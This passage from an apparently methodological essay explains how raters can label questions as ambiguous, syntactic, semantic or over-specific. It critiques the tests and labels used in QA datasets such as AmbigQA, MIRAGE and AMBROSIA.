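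The conjunction test also misses ambiguity when one sense includes the other. Breeders sometimes use "dog" for males only, while most people use it for both sexes, so "How many dogs entered the show?" is ambiguous if the person asking might be a breeder. But "Rex is a dog, and so is Bella" sounds normal even if Bella is female, because the broad sense fits both animals. The affirm-and-deny test catches this ambiguity if the rater thinks of a female, because "Bella is a dog" is true in the broad sense and false in the narrow one.

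Both tests rely on someone's sense that a sentence is odd or that a denial is fair, and scholars have argued about how far to trust that sense. *Intuitions and Ambiguity Tests* (1987) defends one such test against Zwicky and Sadock, who had offered a counterexample and criticized its use of intuitions, though the author admits to having been unclear about generality in an earlier paper. Since specialists disagree about these judgements, raters working quickly through thousands of questions probably will too. The linguistic tests are most useful for checking a single doubtful word.

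### The rewriting test

Min and colleagues replaced these judgements with a writing task. A question counts as ambiguous if a rater can write, for each answer, a clarified question that makes the other answers wrong. The Georgia question qualifies, because naming the country rules out Atlanta and naming the US state rules out Tbilisi. Min and colleagues chose this approach because it handles many kinds of ambiguity without complex guidelines and anyone can understand the result.

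The rewriting test takes research as well as judgement. For most questions, the AmbigQA workers ran several searches and opened several Wikipedia pages. In the development and test portions, two workers labelled each question, and a third checked their work unless their answers matched exactly. Min and colleagues paid $0.75 for each set of answers and $0.15 for each check, so a fully checked question cost $1.65. Skipping the research would save money, but a model that judged ambiguity from the wording alone was right only 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label.

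Writing out the readings also helps raters avoid confusing an ambiguous question with a disputed fact. The automatic classifier used by Huang and colleagues made this mistake with a question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed Franz Liszt's father. It called the question underspecified because the cause of his father's death is open to dispute, but the question has only one reading. A rater who tried to write clarified versions would get stuck, because they could separate the answers only by putting one of the possible diseases into the question.

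The main weakness of the rewriting test is that almost any two correct answers pass it. "Where is the Colosseum?" counts as ambiguous because small edits turn it into "In which city is the Colosseum?" and "In which country is the Colosseum?", which have different answers. AmbigQA has three clarified questions for where the film *Snow White and the Huntsman* was shot: one about the beach scenes (Marloes Sands Beach), one about the castle (Gateholm island) and one about the principal photography (the United Kingdom). The person who typed the original question into Google would probably have been happy with a list. Another entry has two answers for when New York was founded, 1624 and 1664, but the clarified question for 1664 is about when the English took control and renamed the city, which is arguably a different question.

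AmbigQA's workers had to decide how finely to divide a question. Huang and colleagues complain that the workers did this inconsistently, and that searching Wikipedia for every plausible answer turns up ambiguities that depend on detailed knowledge. They therefore left AmbigQA's questions out of the main set they used to choose their classifier. A smaller test set includes some, but only those they had verified by hand.

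Some of AmbigQA's instructions also affected how many questions were labeled ambiguous. Workers could skip a question if it was too subjective or too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?", so the dataset may lack some of the most ambiguous questions. For questions that depend on the date, such as when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out, workers had to write clarified questions for up to three of the most recent events before 1 January 2018. A question with one obvious answer on the day someone asked it could therefore end up with three.

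### The answer-conflict test

Lee and colleagues started from the AmbigQA labels but counted a question as ambiguous only if two of its answers conflict. Answers that can appear together in one response without becoming false or misleading belong to the same reading.

Their guidelines give three rules for merging. Raters merge items on a list, such as the filming locations of the second *Pirates of the Caribbean* film. They also merge descriptions of one thing at different levels of detail, such as a city and its country, and aspects of one thing, such as the band and the vocalist when the question is who sings "Crazy Little Thing Called Love". The list rule would presumably also make the question about *Snow White and the Huntsman* unambiguous.

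None of the rules applies to Tbilisi and Atlanta, so the Georgia question is ambiguous. The rule about levels of detail covers Rome, Italy and Europe, so the Colosseum question is unambiguous.

AmbigQA labels the question "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because its answers include a peak, a state and a country. Lee and colleagues merged these as different levels of detail and relabeled it unambiguous. The new label is open to doubt because "the oldest" could include dead trees. Methuselah, often named as the oldest living bristlecone, is in California, while Prometheus, which was about 4,900 years old, stood in Nevada until a student researcher had it cut down in 1964. If dead trees count, the question has conflicting answers in two states. The words "is located" make this reading unlikely, but a rater has to know about both trees to consider it.

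*The Simpsons* first aired as an animated short on 19 April 1987 and as a prime-time show on 17 December 1989. A programme cannot air for the first time on two dates, so Lee and colleagues label the question of when it first aired ambiguous. The conjunction test does not detect this ambiguity, because "*The Simpsons* began as a series of shorts and became a half-hour show" is a natural sentence.

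The table compares the tests on these four questions. The last column gives the labels from Lee and colleagues, and the rewriting result for the bristlecone question comes from AmbigQA. The other results come from applying each test as described above.

| Question | Affirm and deny | Conjunction | Rewriting | Answer conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous |
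| Where is the Colosseum? | unambiguous | unambiguous | ambiguous | unambiguous |
| Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located? | unambiguous | unambiguous | ambiguous | unambiguous |
| When did *The Simpsons* first air on television? | ambiguous | unambiguous | ambiguous | ambiguous |

The answer-conflict test gives sensible results here, but the wording of the rule leaves a lot to the rater's judgment. "Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta is the capital of the US state" is a single response in which both answers are correct and neither is misleading, so the rule, taken literally, would make even the Georgia question unambiguous. Raters need to be told to combine the bare answers without explaining which reading each belongs to.

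Lee and colleagues also describe the conflict as logical, which is too narrow. One of their ambiguous questions is "What does Billy Preston play?" The answer is basketball for an athlete of that name and piano for a musician. "Billy Preston plays basketball and piano" contains no contradiction, since plenty of people play both. It is misleading only because it suggests that one man plays both. A rater who looks for contradictions will miss this ambiguity, and software that does the same may miss it too.

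The rule about aspects is the hardest to apply. Raters could treat the London premiere and the general release of the first Harry Potter film as two aspects of one release and merge the dates, or they could treat the dates as conflicting, like those of the two first broadcasts of *The Simpsons*. Huang and colleagues would classify a question about the film's release date as underspecified, because one of their categories covers unclear perspective and level of detail. Their example is a question about when the First World War broke out, which could mean politically or militarily. A project that adopts the merge rules should add a rule for dates, since questions about when something happened are very common.

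A deeper problem is that the definition works only if raters can already tell readings apart. In its formal version, a question is ambiguous if two valid answers cannot both be true under a single reading. But Atlanta is a valid answer only because someone has already read "Georgia" as the US state. The practical rule is meant to avoid this circularity by using the answers to decide which readings are the same, but it doesn't always work. There is a University of Georgia in Athens, in the US state, and another in Tbilisi, in the country. If someone asks where the University of Georgia is, "in Georgia" is compatible with both "in Athens" and "in Tbilisi". By the rule, all three answers should belong to one reading, yet Athens and Tbilisi conflict. A rater can still conclude that the question is ambiguous, because one conflicting pair is enough, but can't reliably count the readings using this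 rule.

The possible readings of some questions can't be counted. "Where is the" could be the start of a question about the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower or anything else. Lee and colleagues label such fragments ambiguous because some possible completions have conflicting answers, but they don't try to list the readings.

The test also misses latent ambiguity, where different readings share an answer. Lee and colleagues excluded such questions because a system can answer them without asking the user. That is reasonable for deciding whether to ask, but it makes the label depend on whether the answers happen to match. Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE*, also removed questions whose answers matched, and they acknowledge that this excluded some valid ambiguous cases. One question, about an actor from *Michael Collins* who also appears in *The Phantom Menace*, could be asking for the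 actor or for the character he plays. It was removed because both answers read "Liam Neeson" after a model had shortened them.

It is also unclear how well the test works on questions whose answers depend on the user, because Lee and colleagues removed those before labelling. Huang gives the example "When did we become a unified country?", which a model from Meta answered as if the user were American. The usual answer would be 1861 for an Italian and 1871 for a German. These dates conflict as clearly as Tbilisi and Atlanta do, but the wording has only one meaning, and a system that knew the user's nationality wouldn't need to ask.

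These problems are easier to manage if raters use the tests together. They can write the clarified questions, answer each one, and mark whether any answers conflict. Marking conflicts takes little extra time because the raters have already done the research. A developer who wants to limit unnecessary questions can use only the conflicts, while someone studying latent ambiguity can use all the readings.

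### How common ambiguity is

Lee and colleagues' relabelling of AmbigQA shows how much the choice of test affects the result. Of the 1,679 questions they kept, they changed the labels of 221 (13.2%), moving 206 from ambiguous to unambiguous and 15 the other way. This reduced the number of ambiguous questions from 605 (36%) to 414 (25%).

The 206 questions that changed from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of those that had been ambiguous, did so because Lee and colleagues define ambiguity differently. The 15 that changed the other way did so because the AmbigQA workers had recorded one answer and overlooked a competing reading. These are only 1.4% of the 1,074 questions that had been unambiguous, which suggests that the workers missed few conflicts. The true number may be higher, since finding a missed reading takes the same kind of research as finding it the first time.

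Even before the relabelling, the 36% was well below the shares in AmbigQA, where 51% of development questions and 56% of test questions have several answers. Min and colleagues attribute the higher share in the test portion to an excess of difficult questions. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the 321 questions that Lee and colleagues had removed because their answers change over time. Most of these probably had several answers, because AmbigQA's instructions were to cover as many as three recent events. If all of them did, 926 (46%) of the original 2,000 questions were ambiguous, close to the 47% in AmbigQA's training portion. Putting them back and counting them as ambiguous would also raise the share under the answer-conflict test from 25% to 37%. Removing questions whose answers change over time can therefore affect the share as much as changing the definition of ambiguity.

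In Park and colleagues' data, 61.7% of chatbot queries are ambiguous and 31.0% are multi-hop, including 13.3% that are both. The paper's text gives lower figures, 48.4% for ambiguous queries and 17.7% for multi-hop ones, but its table shows that these exclude the queries that are both.

Read correctly, the table shows that about 43% of the multi-hop queries are ambiguous, compared with 70% of the others. Surprisingly, this is the reverse of what Park and colleagues found in MuSiQue, where ambiguous questions averaged 2.44 steps and unambiguous ones 2.07. Perhaps people who type a complicated question into a chatbot take more care to include the details. It's hard to know, because Park and colleagues don't explain who or what labelled the chatbot queries, or by which test. For the same reason, the 61.7% doesn't show that chatbot queries are more ambiguous than the Google searches in AmbigQA.

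The shares of ambiguous questions in other benchmarks are even less informative about real use, because their builders chose how many to include or produce. In CLAMBER, 48% of the questions are ambiguous. In IN3, a set of 1,369 tasks for AI agents that researchers generated with GPT-4, about 80% are vague. A team that wants to know how often its own users ask ambiguous questions has to label a random sample of their queries, including those whose answers depend on the user or the date.

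## Telling syntactic from semantic ambiguity

After writing two clarified questions with different answers, a rater has to work out why the original question allows both readings. The ambiguity is syntactic if the readings group the words differently, and semantic if the grouping stays the same but a word, name or pronoun stands for something different. This test is easy to apply to the telescope and Georgia questions, but harder to apply to pronouns and fragments, which are assigned different types in different datasets.

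### The two-parse test

A parse is an account of which words in a sentence belong together. To show that a question is syntactically ambiguous, a rater draws two parses of exactly the same words and checks that they ask for different things. Brackets are enough for this, and it helps to turn the difficult part of the question back into a statement. For the telescope question, the two parses are:

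- The detective saw [the suspect] [with the telescope].
- The detective saw [the suspect with the telescope].

In the first parse, "with the telescope" describes how the detective saw the suspect, and in the second it describes the suspect. The telescope could be a different model in each parse, so the question is syntactically ambiguous.

A rater who finds brackets confusing can move the phrase instead. "With the telescope, the detective saw the suspect" can only mean that the detective looked through the telescope. Moving the phrase removes a reading without changing the words, so the ambiguity must come from how the words fit together. Reading the question aloud can also help, because a pause often rules out one parse.

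The parses must also correspond to different requests, because grammar allows many readings that nobody intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could in principle mean that the same person is in every accident. Software that checks only grammar will count such cases. *C3* (2025), a benchmark for spoken conversation, used an automatic tool on dialogues and found syntactic ambiguity in 41.14% of the English sentences and 15.79% of the Chinese ones. People misunderstand far fewer than two in five English sentences, so the English figure probably reflects what the grammar allows.

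Something similar may have happened when Park and colleagues built MIRAGE. Only 176 (2%) of the questions that the four models labelled syntactic reached the finished dataset, compared with 8% of those labelled semantic. Questions were dropped for several reasons, including a lack of evidence on Wikipedia, but they report that syntactic questions often failed because both parses led to the same short answer, or because the syntactic label no longer seemed to fit after a model had written the clarified questions.

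### Where syntactic ambiguity comes from

The prompt that Park and colleagues used to find syntactic ambiguity lists 18 grammatical phenomena, some obscure, such as "right-node raising". Raters don't need to learn all 18, because most are problems of attachment, scope or ellipsis.

Attachment concerns which part of a sentence a phrase describes, like the phrase beginning with "with" in the telescope question. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) tests whether models can translate ambiguous questions into database searches. It contains 362 questions with attachment ambiguity, 501 with scope ambiguity and 414 vague ones. In one attachment question, a user asks to see the screenwriters and editors on a work-for-hire contract. The phrase "on a work-for-hire contract" may describe both groups or only the editors. In the second case, the user wants to see every screenwriter, whatever their contract.

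Saparina and Lapata explain the reading that covers both groups by attaching the phrase about the contract to the verb "show". That seems wrong, because the phrase doesn't describe the showing. It attaches to "screenwriters and editors" as a unit. Their two readings are still correct, which should reassure raters who see two meanings but are unsure of the grammar.

Question words can also attach in two places. In "When did the minister say the bridge would open?", "when" can refer to the minister's statement or to the opening. A rater can easily miss this ambiguity, because someone who asks such a question usually wants to know the opening date.

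Scope is how much of a sentence a word like "and", "or", "every" or "not" applies to. AMBROSIA gives the example "What activities does each gym offer?" The user may want a separate list for each gym (the distributive reading) or only the activities that all the gyms have in common (the collective reading). In the example database, the gyms share only yoga.

The "not" in "On which days are all the museums not open?" leaves it unclear whether the answer should list the days when every museum is closed or the days when at least one is. The "and" and "or" in "Which guests ordered soup and salad or pasta?" allow two groupings. A guest who ordered only pasta counts under "(soup and salad) or pasta" but not under "soup and (salad or pasta)", which requires soup.

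Saparina and Lapata could reliably check that two readings of a question call for different answers. They ran a database search for each reading and confirmed that the results differed and that none was empty. They had to build databases for this, 846 in all, because the collective search in the gym example would return nothing if the gyms had no activity in common. The question would still have two parses, but it wouldn't count as ambiguous under their definition, which depends on the contents of the database. Because they designed the databases to produce each type of ambiguity, their counts don't show that scope ambiguity is more common than attachment ambiguity in real use.

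Ellipsis means leaving out words that the listener can fill in. It causes ambiguity when the listener can fill them in in more than one way. "Who has beaten Federer more often than Nadal?" can mean "more often than Nadal has beaten Federer" or "more often than they have beaten Nadal". Novak Djokovic has 27 wins over Federer and 31 wins over Nadal, and Nadal has 24 wins over Federer. Djokovic is therefore a correct answer under the first reading but not the second.

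The table gives examples of some other phenomena on the list.

| Phenomenon | Question | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Relative-clause attachment | How old is the daughter of the senator who lives in Ohio? | The senator lives in Ohio, or the daughter does. |
| Genitive chain | How old is the brother of the king's wife? | The question is about the queen's brother, or about the woman who married the king's brother. |
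| Complement or adjunct | Who decided on the boat? | Someone chose the boat, or someone made a decision while on board. |
| Gerund or participle | Who dislikes visiting relatives? | Someone dislikes going to see relatives, or dislikes relatives who come to visit. |
| Adjective with "and" | How many old men and women live here? | The count includes all the women, or only the old ones. |
| Scope of "only" | Who only gave flowers to Anna? | Someone gave Anna nothing else, or gave flowers to nobody else. |

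Park and colleagues count "inclusive vs. exclusive 'or'", one of the 18 phenomena, as syntactic, but it doesn't pass the two-parse test. "Which guests ordered soup or salad?" leaves open whether the list should include a guest who ordered both. The words group the same way either way, so the ambiguity is in what "or" means or implies.

Linguists also disagree about whether scope ambiguity is syntactic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the linguist Robert May gave "Every man loves a woman" two underlying structures in 1977, but in 1985 he gave it a single structure that people can interpret in more than one way. The entry also mentions Pietroski and Hornstein, who argue that many such sentences aren't ambiguous and explain their different readings by how people use them.

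LibreTexts' *Scope ambiguities* calls "I did not find many valuable books" a "real semantic ambiguity" because one reading can be true while the other is false. Suppose a library has 600 valuable books and someone finds 300. It is true that there were many they did not find, but false that they found only a few. This example shows that the two readings differ in meaning, as the readings of the telescope question also do, but it doesn't show what causes the difference.

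Published lists of types are no more consistent. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents* (Tanjim, In and colleagues, 2025, the conference version of their survey) places scope under contextual ambiguity. *A Taxonomy of Ambiguity Types for NLP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes eleven types, with separate ones for syntactic, scopal, elliptical and collective/distributive ambiguity. Li, Liu and colleagues say they separate types that pose different challenges for language understanding, and don't mean to satisfy every linguistic theory. In their collective/distributive example, "The students wrote a paper" could mean one joint paper (collective) or one paper each (distributive). AMBROSIA also uses the terms "collective" and "distributive", but for its scope questions.

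Counting all four as syntactic is the simplest way to label questions. The clarified versions of the gym question differ in the scope of "each", while every word keeps the same meaning. Researchers who want to study scope separately can record it as a subtype.

### The sense-swap test

To test for semantic ambiguity, a rater keeps the words grouped the same way and replaces one word or name with a more exact term, then with a different one. If both terms fit and the resulting questions differ in meaning, the ambiguity is semantic.

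This works well for words with unrelated senses. Zhang and colleagues give the example "what are the strategies for saving?" Replacing "saving" with "saving money" makes the question about personal finance, and replacing it with "saving from sins" makes it about religion.

It also works for names that several people or things share, since a rater can write "the athlete Billy Preston" or "the musician Billy Preston". A word can also be both a name and an ordinary noun. In Park and colleagues' example, "Apple revenue in 2012", the user may mean the company or the fruit. The capital letter suggests the company, but many people type queries without capitals.

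In a multi-hop question, changing the sense of one word may require changing the sense of another. In the question about the best-selling pickup from the company that makes the "Mustang", "Mustang" can mean a car or a guitar, and "pickup" can mean a truck or a guitar part, which gives four combinations. Only two make sense, because Ford isn't known for guitar pickups and Fender doesn't make trucks. Raters should try each sense of "Mustang" first, then check which sense of "pickup" fits it.

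The sense-swap test can also give false positives. In "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?", a rater can replace "the World Cup" with "the 2018 World Cup" or "the 2022 World Cup" and get different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people sometimes call "Jane's sister will come to visit" ambiguous when Jane has several sisters. "The World Cup" and "Jane's sister" each have a single meaning that fits more than one thing, so the sentences only lack a detail.

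A rater can separate these cases by asking whether the candidates are the same kind of thing or only share a name. The 2018 and 2022 tournaments are both World Cups in the same sense, just as Jane's sisters are both sisters of Jane, so the World Cup question has a missing detail. The country and the US state share only the name "Georgia", so the Georgia question is semantically ambiguous.

The check casts doubt on the classification of one example in MARCH, which asks for the largest annual event in the birthplace of the performer of "The Birds and the Bees". Park and colleagues treat it as semantic because the title may refer to different performers or versions. If the performer is Jewel Akens, who recorded the song in 1964 and came from Houston, the answer is the Houston Livestock Show and Rodeo. The question is semantically ambiguous if another singer recorded a different song with the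 same title. But if several singers recorded the same song, the title has only one meaning, and the question doesn't specify which recording the user means.

Some authors use "semantic" more broadly. *C3* divides semantic ambiguity into lexical and syntactic types. Its lexical example is "They exchanged addresses in darkness", where "darkness" can mean a lack of light or secrecy. Under this scheme, the telescope question is also semantically ambiguous.

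### Pronouns

The result of the sense-swap test on "When did he land on the moon?" depends on which names replace "he". "Neil Armstrong" and "Buzz Aldrin" both give July 1969, because the two men landed together, while "Alan Shepard" gives February 1971. The words group in the same way with each name, so the ambiguity is semantic by this test.

Park and colleagues classify pronouns inconsistently, which could affect their results. Their prompt for detecting semantic ambiguity includes pronouns, but the 18 phenomena in their prompt for detecting syntactic ambiguity do not. If the models followed these prompts, they would have labeled a question whose only problem was an unclear pronoun as semantically ambiguous. But the prompt for the question-answering system, like the paper's table of types, lists pronouns under syntactic ambiguity, so a system that followed its instructions would give that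 question a different label from the dataset's.

Other researchers use additional labels. In the Adobe study, Tanjim and colleagues call the ambiguity in "What is it?" pragmatic, and their software looks for such ambiguity partly by counting words like "it", "that" and "them". Li and colleagues have a separate type, coreferential ambiguity, for sentences such as "Abby told Brittney that she upset Courtney", where "she" could be Abby or Brittney.

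Two facts support treating pronouns as a matter of syntax. Grammar restricts what they can refer to, since "John loves him" can't mean that John loves himself. Some pronouns also have a reading that no name can express. "Who thinks he will win?" can ask who expects a particular man, mentioned earlier, to win, and then a rater can replace "he" with his name. It can also ask who expects to win, and then "he" stands for each of those people in turn.

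The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a heated debate about whether the ambiguity in "everyone loves his mother" is semantic, syntactic or pragmatic. Both readings have the same brackets and differ only in whether "his" is linked to "everyone". The two-parse test therefore misses this ambiguity unless raters count such links as part of the parse.

Philosophers who hold that "he" has one meaning would object to calling even the moon question semantic, because Armstrong and Shepard do not share the name "he" the way two men share the name Billy Preston. Classifying unclear pronouns as semantic is therefore a convention. It is practical because the clarified questions nearly always differ by a name, and raters can apply the rule without deciding whether "he" has one meaning.

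### Fragments and missing context

CLAMBER defines semantic ambiguity as a lack of context. That definition would also cover the World Cup question, which Zhang and colleagues put in a different category. But all 400 ambiguous questions in the semantic category come from a dataset about unclear pronouns, with the context cut to a single sentence, so the results for this category only measure how models handle unclear pronouns.

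Fragments cause a similar problem for the label "syntactic". The Adobe study applies it to queries like "Business event" and "segment?". The label suits the software that Tanjim and colleagues built, which uses query length and a readability formula to help find badly formed queries.

"Business event" has no syntactic ambiguity by the two-parse test and no semantic ambiguity by the sense-swap test. The user could want a definition, a count or a list, but the two words would mean the same thing in each case.

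A fragment like "Business events?" isn't syntactically ambiguous, even if we treat it as an extreme form of ellipsis. If a user types it after asking "How many segments do I have?", they have left out "How many" and "do I have", but the meaning is obvious. Without the earlier message, the missing words could be almost anything, so there aren't two parses to compare.

In their survey, Tanjim and colleagues define syntactic ambiguity as requiring different parses, but they don't apply that definition consistently. They describe an older detection method as focusing on syntactic ambiguity because it looked for queries with "a defect in their structure". But a query with a defect may have only one parse, and the telescope question is syntactically ambiguous without having a defect.

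Keeping fragments separate matters because fixing a fragment means adding words, while fixing the telescope question means rearranging or replacing the words already there.

### Two questions labelled syntactic in MARCH

The two-parse test also raises doubts about some of the labels in MARCH. One item asks who founded a chain of music-themed restaurants whose first branch was in a certain person's birthplace. Park and colleagues give two clarified questions for it, one referring to the "birthplace of" the person and the other to the place where the person "was born". The answer to both is Isaac Tigrett, a founder of the Hard Rock Cafe, so the item didn't reach the final dataset, which excludes questions whose short answers match.

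Park and colleagues regret losing this item because they regard the clarified questions as distinct interpretations with different grammatical structures. The structures do differ, but the questions are paraphrases, since a person's birthplace is the place where they were born. The two-parse test requires a single wording with two structures and two meanings. These questions are worded differently and mean the same thing, so the filter correctly removed the item, though only by accident.

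The prompt for writing clarified questions may explain the mistake. It describes the question as syntactically ambiguous and requires at least two rewrites with different structures. Even if the label is wrong, the model has to produce two rewrites, and the easiest way is to paraphrase. A rater who has to fill in two boxes on a form may do the same, so the form should include the option "I can't find a second reading".

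The other item asks who won "the Indy Car Race" in the most populous city of the state that contains Yuma's library district. The city is Phoenix, Arizona. Park and colleagues label the question syntactic and give Álex Palou and Hélio Castroneves as the answer. Their system answered Mario Andretti, who won at Phoenix in 1993, and they marked this answer wrong for failing to resolve the "event scope and multiple winners".

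The question's original wording, "largest populated city", can be parsed as the city with the largest population or as the largest of the cities that have people in them. Both descriptions fit Phoenix, so choosing between them doesn't change which city is meant. It is unclear, however, which race and year the user means. Phoenix hosted IndyCar races in many years, and all of them are IndyCar races in the same sense, so the question is missing a detail.

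The official answer is also hard to defend under any parse. IndyCar's last race at Phoenix before the dataset came out was in 2018, and Palou joined the series in 2020. He has won the Indianapolis 500, as has Castroneves, but that race takes place in Indiana. Andretti is a better answer than Palou.

Park and colleagues printed these two items as examples of failure, one in building the dataset and one in their system's answers. The items may therefore not be typical, and they don't show how many of the 739 syntactic labels in MARCH are wrong. Anyone who plans to use the syntactic questions should first try to draw two parses for each question in a random sample.

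### An order of questions for raters

Raters can settle most cases by asking these questions in order:

1. Do the earlier messages make the meaning clear? If so, the question is not ambiguous in this conversation.
2. Is it a complete question? If not, label it a fragment and stop.
3. Do the clarified questions ask for different things? If they are only paraphrases, look for another reading, and label the question unambiguous if there is none.
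4. Can the original words be grouped differently to produce both readings, or can a word like "each" or "not" apply to more or less of the sentence? Can the omitted words be filled in differently? If any of these is true, label the question syntactic.
5. With the grouping unchanged, does replacing one word or name produce both readings, and do the things it could stand for merely share that word or name? If so, label the question semantic. Do the same if an unclear pronoun is the cause.
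6. Do the clarified questions add a time, place, person or purpose that the original leaves out? If so, label the question as having a missing detail.

A question can be ambiguous in more than one way, so raters who find one type should still check the rest of the list. They should count each ambiguity only once.

The order of the tests matters when the grouping and the sense change together. In "Did Anna see her duck?", "duck" can be a noun for the bird or a verb for lowering the head, so the sentence has a different structure in each reading. Raters who ask about grouping first will label the question syntactic, and the sense-swap test won't apply, because it requires the grouping to stay the same.

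"Who is drawing on the bus?" is similarly ambiguous, because the person may be sitting inside the bus or drawing on its surface. Li and colleagues use a similar sentence as an example of syntactic ambiguity. "On" has a slightly different sense in each reading, but "on the bus" also has a different role, describing either where the person is or what they are drawing on.

The list does not settle cases where a word has closely related senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "dogs are healthy pets" can mean that dogs tend to be healthy or that they are good for their owners' health. If a user asks which breeds make healthy pets, a rater may see two senses of "healthy" or one broad sense covering both. The word "in" is even harder to classify, because people can be in a car, in therapy or in the Mafia, and it isn't clear whether these are separate senses or one very general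 idea of containment.

Questions like "Is the chicken ready to eat?" are hard to classify. The chicken may be ready to eat something or ready to be eaten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which these readings have different underlying structures, with "the chicken" understood as the subject of "eat" in one and its object in the other. But a rater who draws brackets will probably draw the same ones for both readings, and can separate the readings by replacing "chicken" with "hen" or "roast chicken". That rater will label the ambiguity semantic, while a linguist may label it syntactic. Both would write the same clarified questions, and a system could use either label to ask whether the user means a chicken that will eat or one that will be eaten.

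## Recognising general ambiguity and missing detail

A question with only one parse and no word with two senses can still miss what the user wants. It has general ambiguity if it is narrower than what the user needs, and missing detail if it leaves out something the answer depends on. The clarified questions usually show which it is, because raters fix general ambiguity by removing a condition and missing detail by adding one.

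### Questions that are too narrow

The search query "mirror effect in small room" can need both narrowing and broadening. Tang and colleagues give five clarifying questions for it. Three narrow the query to one aspect of mirrors. The other two broaden it, offering tips on decorating small rooms or making the most of the space without mentioning mirrors. A user who only wanted the room to feel bigger might learn from those tips that a smaller sofa would help more than a mirror.

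Park and colleagues illustrate this type of ambiguity with the question "In which year did the city center host the Olympics?" They assume the user wants the years in which the whole metropolitan area hosted the Games, since Olympic events take place at venues across a city. A system should therefore widen the search to the metropolitan area, list the Olympic venues there, and match them to years. A system that searches only the centre misses the other venues and may find no answer.

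This example also has a missing detail, because it doesn't name a city, and widening the search won't help until the user supplies one. "In which year did central London host the Olympics?" is a cleaner example. London hosted the Games in 1908, 1948 and 2012, and the main stadium was outside the centre each time. Someone who asks this probably wants those three years.

### Three signals from a search engine

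To find over-specific questions automatically, Park and colleagues gave their models three numbers along with each question. The first is H(q), the number of hits a search for the question returns. Very few hits suggest that the question is too narrow.

The second number measures how far the words in the top results differ from the words in the whole collection of documents. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated as a sum over all words:

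D = sum over words of P(word in top results) × log [P(word in top results) / P(word in collection)]

Suppose the documents contain only two words. "Population" makes up 90% of the collection and "May" makes up 10%, but each makes up half of the top results. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits. It would be 0 if the two words appeared in the same proportions in the top results as in the collection. A high value is supposed to show that the search is relying too heavily on special terms such as dates, numbers or quoted phrases.

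The third number is the ratio of hits after and before removing one constraint:

ρ(q) = H(question without the constraint) / H(q)

Suppose "What was the population of Tbilisi on 4 May 1998?" returns 3 hits, and removing the day and month raises this to 240. The ratio is 80, so the exact date is probably excluding many useful documents. Now suppose the same question about Ushguli, a Georgian mountain village, also returns 3 hits, but removing the day and month raises this only to 4. The ratio is 1.33, so the search finds little because the collection has very little about the village's population, not because of the date. The ratio distinguishes the two cases even though both original questions return the same number of hits.

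Each signal can mislead. A search about photosynthesis returns passages full of the word "chlorophyll", which is rare elsewhere, so the divergence is high even if the question contains no constraint worth removing. The ratio can't be calculated if the original question returns no hits, although that may be when a constraint does the most harm. The ratio would be high for "Who won the 1998 World Cup?", because many more documents discuss the World Cup in general than the 1998 tournament, but removing the year would turn a clear question into one with a missing detail.

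The ratio also can't detect the standard examples of general ambiguity, "city center" and "mirror effect". The prompt defines the ratio as the largest increase in hits after removing a number, a date or a quoted phrase, and neither example is any of these.

The prompt tells the model to use its "expertise" and apply "no hard thresholds", so it's unclear whether a ratio of 5 is high enough. Another team could reproduce the labels only by running the same models on the same prompt with the same search engine. A team that wants to use these signals should first have people label a sample of questions, then choose cut-offs that fit those labels.

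The signals are harder to interpret for questions in MuSiQue, which often describe things indirectly, with phrases like "the country where X was born". A long question full of such phrases will match few documents however broad the user's interest is, which may help explain why the models labelled 47% of the MuSiQue questions over-specific. In the prompt for writing broader versions, Park and colleagues tell the model to replace such a phrase with the country's name if it is obvious. That makes the question easier to search for but no broader, because the answer stays the same.

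The same prompt requires at least two broader versions of each question, although the definition implies only that one broader question would serve the user better. The filters then removed questions whose two short answers matched. Of the 11,703 questions that the models labelled over-specific, only 232 (2%) reached MIRAGE. Park and colleagues attribute the losses to cases that were too broad for the questions, evidence and answers to match. Some losses may also come from requiring two different answers to a single question with an unnecessary condition.

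### Whether this is ambiguity at all

The question about Tbilisi's population has only one reading, and any doubt is about why the user asked. It is therefore unambiguous by a strict definition, and it is not general in the linguists' sense either.

The retrieval signals don't measure the user's intent either. If Wikipedia's editors wrote 200 articles about Ushguli, the ratio for the village question could rise from 1.33 to 50, and a model might change its label from clear to ambiguous even though neither the question nor the user had changed. Lee and colleagues object to labels that depend on one model's knowledge, and the same objection applies to labels that depend on one collection's contents.

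The best argument for keeping the type is that people often ask a narrower question than the one they need answered. *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) cites the information scientist Nicholas Belkin, who argued in 1980 that people can't state exactly what they need, because the need comes from a gap in their knowledge. For example, a programmer might ask how to get the last three characters of a file name when they want the file's type. A system that answers only the literal question would give them a method that works for "photo.jpg" but fails for "photo.jpeg".

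This is a good reason to record the problem, but it doesn't make the question ambiguous. A question that seems too narrow also calls for a different response from an ambiguous one. When it's unclear which Georgia the user means, any answer may be about the wrong place, but a system can answer a narrow question as asked and then add something broader. For example, it can explain how to get the last three characters and mention that file extensions vary in length. A user who did want three characters then has only one extra sentence to read.

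A rater can decide whether to mark a question as too narrow by asking whether the user would accept an answer to the broader question if the narrow one had no answer. Most people who ask for Tbilisi's population on 4 May 1998 would accept a figure for the year, but nobody who asks who won the 1998 World Cup would accept the 1994 winner. The rater may still guess wrong, for instance if the user is a lawyer whose case depends on the exact date, so earlier messages that reveal the user's purpose are better evidence than the question alone.

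### Disputed definitions

"What is the highest mountain in Europe?" may look over-specific because the answer depends on the constraint "in Europe". If Europe extends to the crest of the Caucasus, the answer is Mount Elbrus in Russia, at 5,642 metres. If it ends at the lowlands north of the Caucasus, the answer is Mont Blanc, which is more than 800 metres lower.

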